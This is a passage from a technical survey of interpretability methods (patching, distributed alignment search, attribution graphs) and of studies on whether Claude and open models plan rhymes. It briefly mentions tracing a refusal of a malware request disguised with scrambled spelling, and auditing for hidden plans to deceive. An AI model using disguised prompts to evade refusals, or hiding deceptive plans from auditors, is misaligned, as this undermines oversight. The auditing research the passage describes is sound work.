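where $m(C)$ is the result when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result when they ablate everything. Completeness replaces $m(C)$ with the result of ablating the circuit itself, so it should be near 0, while faithfulness should be near 1. (This is a different quantity from the completeness score of an attribution graph.) If the preference is 5 in the full model, 4.5 with only the circuit, 1 without the circuit and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness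 is 0.2. The second score shows that something outside the circuit also contributes.

### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into another. A researcher could record the activation at "Oakland" at some layer and substitute it for the one at "Dallas". If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the activation carries information that determines the answer. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information is.

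The inserted activation comes from a real prompt, so it is less likely than a zero to put the model in a strange state. But it carries over everything that differs between the two prompts at that point, so the test can't show whether the city or the state made the difference. Swapping the California features could. Patching components one at a time can also miss a joint effect. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies rhyming in Gemma-3-27B. Patching single attention heads (the units within attention that each move information separately) had no measurable effect, but patching five together often changed the rhyme.

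Path patching tests a particular route. To check whether a few heads carry the state from "Dallas" to the final token, a researcher would first run the Dallas prompt with the Oakland activation inserted and save those heads' outputs at the final token. The researcher would then rerun the Dallas prompt, inserting only the saved outputs. If the answer becomes "Sacramento", the route through those heads is enough to change it. Other routes might also be enough, but there are far too many to test, so the researcher needs a hypothesis about which ones matter.

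### Searching for a subspace

A whole activation is often too much to swap, and the researcher may not have a feature for the concept. Distributed alignment search looks for a few directions in the activation that carry the concept, and swaps only the part that lies along them. With $h_b$ for the activation in the run to be changed and $h_s$ for the one in the source run, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

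The columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Training adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the swap produces the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts. If two or three directions out of thousands are enough, and the swap works on new prompts, this is evidence that the model represents the state separately from the city.

But training selects the directions for their effect, so it can find a route that the model doesn't use. For example, an activation might have two numbers. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on ordinary prompts, but a negative value would make later layers promote "Sacramento". The model passes information about the state to later layers by another route.

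The search can choose the diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Dallas activation is (1, 0) and the Oakland activation is (−1, 0), so their difference is (−2, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (−1, −1), and adding it to the Dallas activation gives (0, −1). The second number is now negative, so the answer changes to "Sacramento". The swap will work for every pair of prompts about Texas and California, including ones left out of training, although the model never uses either number to pass on the state.

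Some checks can expose this. Swapping each number separately has no effect, and the model never produces an activation like (0, −1) by itself. Researchers can also run the same search on a model with random weights, where it should fail. More of these false routes are available to a search that can use more directions or more complicated transformations.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Attribution graphs describe the local replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by ablating features in the original 18-layer model on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is good but far from exact. They also perturbed both models in the same way. One layer later, the changes were similar in direction (a cosine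 similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the two models diverged further with each layer. The long chains of steps that make the graphs interesting are therefore their least certain part.

On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. When the researchers asked Claude to write malware, in a request with scrambled capitals and spelling, it refused. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. An auditor will want to study strange inputs like this one, but a transcoder is likely to do worst on them because they differ from its training data.

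Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find out why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to ask why those features were off. Ameisen and colleagues could see this only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

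These problems help explain why the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Another major reason is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given rather than explaining them.

### Explaining attention

Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word.

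Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking up the attention score, the number that determines how strongly one position attends to another. For each head, it is a product of the two activations with a fixed table of weights. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,(v_i^{\top} W v_j)$$

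Here $x_q$ is the activation at the attending position, built from features $v_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and $x_k$ is the activation it attends to, built from features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$. The full version has extra terms for constants and errors. The researchers list the largest terms and record how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

For the Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in those heads' attention scores, the model began to predict generic aunt names. This required intervening on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending.

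Claude seems to check whether a banana is yellow without first recalling its colour and then comparing. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. When the colour features that these heads read were changed from yellow to red, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

One drawback of the new method is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear, because it uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. Errors also still limit what the method can show. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that heads attend to an option marked by "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how the model had worked out which option was correct.

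Other groups have tried replacing attention as well. A team at Fudan University builds graphs with separate nodes for interpretable attention units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes these graphs available for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and the site has also redrawn the Dallas graph in this form. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further so that each position attends to few others. The altered model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attention effects in its graphs. But unless the developer released the altered model, an auditor would be examining a different model from the one released.

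### Tracing circuits in neurons

Arora and colleagues trace circuits directly through MLP neurons instead of using a transcoder. This avoids reconstruction errors and the need to train a second network. For verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making it about as compact as circuits made of SAE features.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of that model. Their algorithm picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the ones in Claude. Steering five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Across 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Selecting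 neurons by hand and using a separate steering strength for each group could have led them to see the circuit they hoped to find. Still, finding a similar circuit in another company's model, with a different method, makes it much less likely that the two-step route is an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed clearly worse than transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier team selected neurons only by how active they were, not by their influence on the output. Some later support for neurons came from Anthropic itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that features nearly identical to single neurons made up about half of all feature activity in late layers. They also found that keeping only the most active neurons and applying a small learned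 correction gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did.

This is consistent with the earlier point that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as readable as transcoder features when strongly active, but less readable across their full range of activity. Neurons also do badly on narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase about three-quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Small groups of neurons also explain only part of what a model does. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of recurring groups in a search of ten million prompts. On new prompts, these groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer 10.3% of the time, and of twelve or more layers 3.3% of the time.

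### Open tools

Anthropic released the *circuit-tracer* library in May 2025. It computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, displays them in a browser and lets users set features to chosen values. The Neuronpedia website offers the same functions without programming. Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Training the transcoders takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, would take about 210 hours for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for this step, trained one for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s and reports replacement scores of about 0.8. Designs are still improving, but slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026),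 from November, raised the replacement score by 0.04 over a comparable design with the same number of active features. All of these tools require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can use them on Llama or Qwen but not on Claude.

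## Does Claude choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme before writing the line in at least one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after "a starving". The text alone doesn't show whether the model chose "rabbit" before it began the line or only when it reached the end.

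### Improvisation and planning

The researchers considered two hypotheses. Claude might improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that both rhymes and fits. Or it might plan, starting with a candidate for the last word and using it to choose the words that lead to it.

According to Anthropic's summary, the team found that Claude plans its rhymes, although they had set out to show that it doesn't. Improvisation had seemed more likely because models are trained to predict the next token. The team expected to find two parallel paths that met at the last word, one promoting words that made sense and the other promoting words that rhymed. Because the result contradicted their expectation, wishful interpretation is less of a worry here than usual.

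A model that doesn't plan its rhyme can reach the end of a line with no suitable word available. If it had followed a line ending in "grab it" with "His hunger lasted until the following", no sensible next word would rhyme. A model that reliably ends its lines with sensible rhymes might therefore be planning, but it might also be using stock phrases or finding a rhyme late from a large vocabulary. Researchers can only distinguish these explanations by examining what the model computes before it writes the line.

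The line break, which is a token with its own activations, is a good place to look for planning. Attention in these models only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing in the second line can affect the activations at the line break. If a feature for "rabbit" is active there, it can't be a response to "like a starving".

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers computed an attribution graph by working back from the output "rabbit". Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, feed into features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". At the line break, these rhyme features activate features for candidate endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then feed into "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, which promote "rabbit" as the output.

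The full graph also includes other groups of features that promote earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". One feature in the late layers lowers the score of "rabbit" while raising the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect, but aren't sure, that features of this kind regulate the model's confidence.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" as a sign of planning, because the model holds alternatives rather than a single prediction of its own output. This is weak evidence by itself, since a prediction could also include two possible endings. Their location on the line break is also inconclusive, because the same study found several cases in which the model stored important information on line breaks or punctuation. For example, features for harmful requests were often active on the line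 break after a user's message. The case for planning therefore depends on what happens when researchers change the "rabbit" feature.

### Changing the features on the line break

The researchers then tested the graph on Claude itself, first checking the effect on the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features on the line break, the model ended with "habit", the other candidate. Perrigo reports in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* that suppressing the rhyme feature produced "jaguar", an animal that doesn't rhyme. This suggests that the rhyme features limit the candidates to words with the right sound, and the features for particular words determine which of those words the model uses.

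The researchers next tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at one token at a time, then measured how likely the model was to predict a different last word. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it played the same role as "rabbit" does here. The intervention had an effect only when they applied it at the line break.

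Part of this result was predictable, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the line break, so there was nothing to suppress anywhere else. Injecting "green" is more informative. An injected word should have the most effect just before the output, where it has the shortest route to the next token. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found that pattern in much smaller open models, even with randomly chosen features. In Claude, adding "green" just before the rhyme did nothing, but adding it before the line began changed the ending. This would be hard to explain if the intervention had simply forced a word into the output.

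Jacopin points out that the result combines three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. Only the second and third claims make the result evidence of planning, because the first would be compatible with improvisation if the one effective position were the last one.

### Why the words before the rhyme matter more

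A feature on the line break could determine the last word even if the model doesn't plan the line. The model might generate possible rhymes early but not use them until it reaches the last word. If it does plan the line around the rhyme, changing the feature should also change the words leading up to the rhyme.

| How the model works | Is "rabbit" active on the line break? | Does suppressing it there change the last word? | Does it change the words in between? |
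|---|---|---|---|
| It picks a rhyme at the end | No | No | No |
| It lists rhymes early but uses them only at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| It builds the line around the rhyme | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows both involve forward planning, in which an early representation causes a particular later word. The third row also involves backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the planned one.

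Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the stricter standard into a formal test. In their test, a model counts as planning for a later word if it has a feature that promotes that word, and if suppressing that feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one of the words in between, and removes the later word from the output. They exclude cases where the suppression turns the output into nonsense.

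The carrot couplet shows why the words before the rhyme matter. After "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" is an easy choice and "habit" makes no sense, because the earlier words have largely determined the ending. To end on "habit" and still make sense, a model has to write a different line.

To find out whether the planned word shaped the line, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features on the line break appeared in it. These features promoted a group of others that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a", and a comparison is a convenient way to end a line about a hungry man with an animal. Nainani and colleagues recount that when Lindsey's team suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead of the comparison "like a starving rabbit".

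The researchers then repeated their interventions and had the model write the whole second line again, taking 500 samples for each intervention. The model changed the structure of the line to suit the new ending. When they injected "green", for example, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

Lindsey and colleagues compare rhyme planning to the cosine problem, where the model also worked backwards from its target. Working backwards is good technique in a poem but misleading in a calculation, so the distinction between forward and backward planning matters outside poetry.

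The "rabbit" feature might cause the change to "like" without being a target for the end of the line. When strongly active, it could make everything associated with rabbits more likely, including comparisons with animals. The carrot couplet can't rule this out, because a rabbit suits its subject so well.

### Injecting a rhyme into 25 poems

The researchers also injected the "rabbit" or the "green" feature in a random sample of 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 lines out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

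The injected word usually came last in the line, though it could have appeared anywhere if the injection had only made the model more likely to write about rabbits or greenery. Injection does not always affect the rhyme. Jacopin found that injecting a word on the line break in small open models typically made it the first word of the line and left the rhyme unchanged.

Some of the examples are also too awkward to be explained by a change of subject. One poem began "There once was a bot named Claude" and originally continued "Whose responses were never flawed". With "green" injected, the second line became "who tried to be helpful and green". Nothing in the poem calls for "green", but the model seems to have written a line that would end with it anyway. With "rabbit" injected, a poem about a reader's books ended on pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". The verbs prepare for the ending,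 as "like" did in the carrot couplet.

The new lines often didn't rhyme. For example, "The silver moon casts its gentle light" was followed by a line ending in "green". The later steps therefore seem to use the planned word whether or not it rhymes with the first line. This fits the circuit, in which the rhyme features act before the candidate words become active.

One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". If the researchers counted it towards the 70%, they were counting more loosely than their description suggests. Because a hare is a similar animal, the line also suggests that the feature may carry the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word itself. In that case, the model sometimes plans for an idea rather than an exact ending.

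### How much the study can support

The 70% figure measures how often an injected feature can control the ending, whether or not the model had planned a word of its own, so it doesn't estimate how often Claude plans. The experiment shows that later steps respond to an artificial signal placed where the model can use it, but not that the model normally puts such a signal there itself.

Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about normal behaviour, because the model had activated that feature on its own. But the researchers pushed the feature below zero, which does more than remove it. The change to "habit" is consistent with removing one of two candidates, and random damage would be unlikely to produce another rhyme. Still, the detailed version of this test comes from one couplet.

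Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder, which had 30 million features, may have lacked features for some of the planned words, or that Claude may not always plan. If the first explanation is right, Claude could be planning nearly every rhyme, whereas under the second it improvises about half of the time. Claude may also plan in fewer than half of the poems, because a feature can be present without shaping the line, and the researchers don't report running the full set of tests on every poem.

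They also chose their case studies because the method worked on them. They call the examples existence proofs and say the selection is undoubtedly biased. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for showing that a mechanism exists, but it gives little evidence of how common the mechanism is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What’s the plan?*, describe the study as qualitative, which seems fair except for the injection test.

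The position test has further gaps. Jacopin notes that it used a single poem and that the paper doesn't state how strongly the researchers steered. The test also injected only one feature, "green". In one of the small models Jacopin tested, replacing the injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. One example therefore can't show whether Claude's response to "green" is typical of planned words.

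Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the position result from start to finish, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder are both closed. Tests on open models have given mixed results, which the next section covers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports similar evidence from a different tool and a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Text decoded from that model's activations showed a plan to end a couplet on "rabbit" before the model reached the rhyme.

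Even if Claude plans most of its rhymes, a rhyme is an unusually simple plan. The target is a single word, and the model can represent two alternatives with a feature for each. A plan for a long argument or a piece of software couldn't work this way, because no fixed set of features could include one for every possible plan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features might combine to represent more complex plans, but they leave open how. An auditor looking for a plan to deceive someone would therefore have no single feature like "rabbit" to search for, unless the plan depended on a concept the tools could already find.

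## Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Most open language models can carry a rhyme from the end of one line to the end of the next, but there is much less evidence that they build the second line around it. Three 2026 studies tested this on models whose weights anyone can download and reached different conclusions, though all three included Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning, which happens in a model's activations and never appears in its output, as a universal mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead when they complete a couplet. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that uses the line break the way Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

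### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude models write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each family to compute difference-of-means vectors for steering from one rhyme to another. Then, while a model read one of the remaining 20 lines, they added 1.5 times the vector at a single token, either the last word of the line or the line break after it, whichever worked better.

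Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly every model, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. The exceptions were two models that already rhymed poorly.

This is evidence of forward planning as Maar and colleagues define it. To test for backward planning, they checked whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme. They removed the last word from each couplet's second line and had the model supply a new one without the first line in the prompt. The prompt "And stood for years, enduring every" doesn't include "brick", the word the line should rhyme with. If the model still supplies "trick", or another word with that sound, more often than chance, the line itself must favour the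 rhyme. They estimated chance from how often the other rhyme families appeared.

All 23 models beat chance. The topic of a couplet could explain some of this, because a line that follows one about the night sky might well end in "bright" whether or not the model planned it. Topic is a harder way to explain why lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs, even though the first line had been written for a different rhyme.

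The vectors mostly control a sound and have less influence over which word the model picks. Steering between the rhyming words "night" and "light" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. In Claude, by contrast, the features on the line break represented particular words.

Jacopin repeated the steering experiment on three of the models and objects to comparing its results across models. The steering vector had a length of 4.0 in a small Llama model and 116.1 in a small Gemma model, so multiplying both by 1.5 changes the models' activations by very different amounts. This difference may matter less than it appears to, since a long vector is a small change relative to large activations, but it is still a reason not to read much into which models scored highest.

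### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same representation produces both forward and backward planning. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is forward planning, but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

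Choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun like "accountant" is about the simplest case that could involve both. The researchers used 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records", which Claude 4 Sonnet wrote and they checked by hand. The correct article was "an" for 105 of them. The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose steadily with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right. As described in an earlier section, switching off the features for the coming noun made the models worse at producing "an", and strengthening those features made them better at it.

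There are two ways to explain this without planning. The first is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an", perhaps because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the feature again but froze all the others, leaving only its direct effect on the output. The effects were much weaker, and strengthening the feature now hurt as often as it helped. The feature therefore seems to work largely through later features that promote the right article.

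The second explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so it has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a counting task. Given that there were five dogs and four of them left, a model must continue "Now there" with "is 1" or "are 1". A model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single unit, yet the models with 8 billion or more parameters always chose "is" correctly. Smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

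Maar and colleagues ran a control on a similar question with Gemma-3-27B. In the question, all but three of seven keys had been lost, and the model normally answered "are 3". When the researchers steered the model at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, it never answered "1". So on this question, the steering vector had changed the number the model was going to give, and the verb had changed to match.

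These results are good evidence of planning over a distance of one word. Choosing the right article is next-word prediction, but it also involves planning, because the model predicts "an" well by first representing the noun. The ability seems to vary between tasks, though. On a Spanish version, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", none of the Qwen-3 models got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few features for the coming noun.

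### Qwen-3 finds its rhymes late

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3-32B write 985 first lines for couplets on 43 topics, which made it less likely that the models they tested had memorised the poems. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme, or about 80% if the rhyme only needed a matching vowel, as in "page" and "craze".

They then computed attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, most of the graphs show a late search for the rhyme:

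1. The model writes the first part of the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Features that respond to the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are active.
4. Matching sound features become active in the second line and promote a word that rhymes.

The researchers tested the second step by strengthening the "near the end of a line" features when a model had written only three tokens. All but the smallest model then produced a rhyme more than two words early. Suppressing the features cut the share of rhymes to below 20% on couplets these models had previously rhymed.

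To look for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, they changed more than when the researchers sampled a different line at random.

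The researchers still had to test whether the new words suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the altered line, then had the model finish each one while they continued to steer it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, but it should have done so more often from the altered line if it had built that line around the new rhyme. When the researchers stopped steering, the model ended the altered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new words had done little to rule that rhyme out.

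The models showed some signs of planning over short distances. In a few of the graphs, a feature for a particular word was active before the model reached that word, such as a "night" feature in a line that ended with "in the night". The researchers strengthened such features while the models continued ordinary children's stories. Strengthening a "dream" feature sometimes produced "a recurring dream", where the adjective leads up to the noun. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had a suitable phrase leading up to the word.

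### Information at the line break

In Claude, the features for "rabbit" were active on the line break, and changing them there changed the line that followed. Ma and Rui investigated whether other models store the rhyme there and whether they use it. They call a position a planning site if replacing its activation with one from a prompt with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

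They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets. They removed the second lines, let each model write its own, and trained linear probes to predict the last word of that line. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the line break did much better than one on the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3 this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. The smaller Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear advantage. On ordinary prose, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words, so the couplet probes weren't just picking up what any text reveals about its continuation.

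Patching gave very different results. The researchers used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and sampled 20 completions for each. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the line-break activation at a single layer produced the other prompt's rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). No other model came close to that rate, even when the researchers replaced the activation at every layer at once.

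| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word works in the early layers and mostly stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost exclusively from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching up to three heads did almost nothing, but patching all five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. When the researchers passed on only what the heads had read from the rhyme word, the figure was 57%, or about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Random sets of heads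 had no effect. This is strong evidence for a compact mechanism, but five pairs of prompts are too few to show that the same heads handle every rhyme.

Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the line break worked well in only four of their 23 models: Gemma-3-27B and the much smaller Gemma-2-9B, each with and without instruction tuning. Ma and Rui did not include Gemma-2-9B, but the two groups agree about Gemma-3-27B despite using different methods. Maar and colleagues also found a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active on the line break after the first line of a couplet but not on the one after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B isn't active on the line break at all.

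Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, because a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model does and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't. Something in the design or training of the Gemma models may be responsible, but nobody has identified it.

### Why the studies disagree

Changing the activation at the last word of the first line is almost the same as changing the word itself, so it can change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan. Suppose a model improvises, and retrieves the rhyme sound only when it nears the end of the second line. If a researcher has replaced the "-ing" sound of "wing" with "-ight", the model will retrieve "-ight" and end on "light". The experiment shows where the model gets the rhyme sound from, but not whether it had already chosen an ending when it began the second line.

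Most of the evidence for forward planning across the 23 models is of this kind, because only four of them respond strongly to steering at the line break. In the most capable models, Maar and colleagues could compute a working steering vector from a single pair of lines, which makes the vector little more than the difference between two rhyme words.

Steering at the line break isn't conclusive either, because a model could store the sound there and still not retrieve it until late in the second line. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the effect of steering. Replacing only these heads' outputs recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually make a difference only near the end of the second line. This looks a lot like the late search that Hanna and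 Ameisen describe in Qwen-3.

Whether a model plans a whole line therefore depends on the evidence about the words in the middle, and each study handled these differently.

| Study | Test of whether the line suits its rhyme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Without the first line, does the model restore the rhyme more often than chance? | Yes, in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Under steering, does the altered line yield the new rhyme more often than the original line? | No clear difference |
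| Ma and Rui | None; they score only the final rhyme | No result |

The first two results can both be right. In an invented example, a model without access to the first line finishes "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word 15% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, which easily passes the first test. When steered towards "-ick", the model might produce such a word 42% of the time from this line and 40% from a line written for another rhyme. Those rates are too close to pass the second test, because a model steered towards a sound can usually find a rhyme whichever line it starts from.

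A model could also pass the first test by looking up the rhyme only two or three words before the end. That would be early enough to write "every trick" or "golden light", but the rest of the line would be unplanned. A steering vector averaged over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" could also carry the topic of light as well as the sound, which would make "golden" more likely. This is less of a concern for families such as "-ip", whose words have little in common in meaning.

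The second test also has weaknesses. The steered models produced the new rhyme less than half of the time, and many of their failures probably had nothing to do with the line, so a modest benefit from a better line would be hard to detect. Hanna and Ameisen also acknowledge that the rule for finding sound features missed many of them, so some of the original rhyme may have remained after steering.

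The claim that planning is universal therefore holds only in a weak sense. Models of many sizes represent the sound they will need, and this representation influences at least the last few words of the line. None of the three studies shows an open model doing what Claude did in the carrot couplet, where it planned the word "rabbit" and so set up a comparison several words in advance.

### Smaller and larger models

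Jacopin ran a patching test on Gemma-2-2B in September 2026, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word before the line break. When Jacopin replaced one poem's line-break activation with the other's at every layer, 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could easily be due to chance. The two poems' activations at the line break differed, so the model had stored something about the rhyme word there, but it didn't use that information for the rhyme. The same was true of most of the models Ma and Rui tested. Jacopin describes planning in these small models as "not recovered", which allows for a plan in a form the tests couldn't detect.

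The same study shows that rhyme counts can be misleading. When Jacopin injected the word "around" at the line break, the number of lines ending in a rhyme for it rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But the injection usually put "around" at the start of the line, and some lines repeated it at the end. After Jacopin excluded lines in which the word appeared before the ending, there were 20 rhymes without steering and 4 with it.

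Larger models may plan more, and the type of training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training on text does little to make a model prepare for later words. If the model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from the correct text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from the words it actually wrote, so preparing a sentence badly can lower its reward. If this explanation is right, models with a lot of reinforcement learning could plan further ahead than Qwen-3 does. Maar and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on planning than the untuned versions, which is consistent with this explanation, although tuning also made them better at rhyming.

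There is little direct evidence from the largest models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool used in the Claude Opus 4.6 example in the previous section. The tool decodes activations into text, which Anthropic warns sometimes contains invented details. Even an accurate reading would show only that the model represented "rabbit" early, not that this affected the line.

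### What a probe can tell an auditor

A probe on the line break in Llama-3.1-70B can predict the rhyme fairly well. But replacing everything the model had stored at that position changed the rhyme only 2% of the time, so the model was getting its rhyme from somewhere else. An auditor who used only the probe might wrongly conclude that the model had made a plan at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap outside poetry. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3-8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 (1 is perfect) at almost every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other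 animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal stayed.

One explanation is that the opening sentence already makes some animals more likely than others, and the probe detects those clues before the model has selected an animal. The model may also store the same clues at other tokens, which the replacement didn't change. In an extreme case, a probe could predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model doesn't need to plan.

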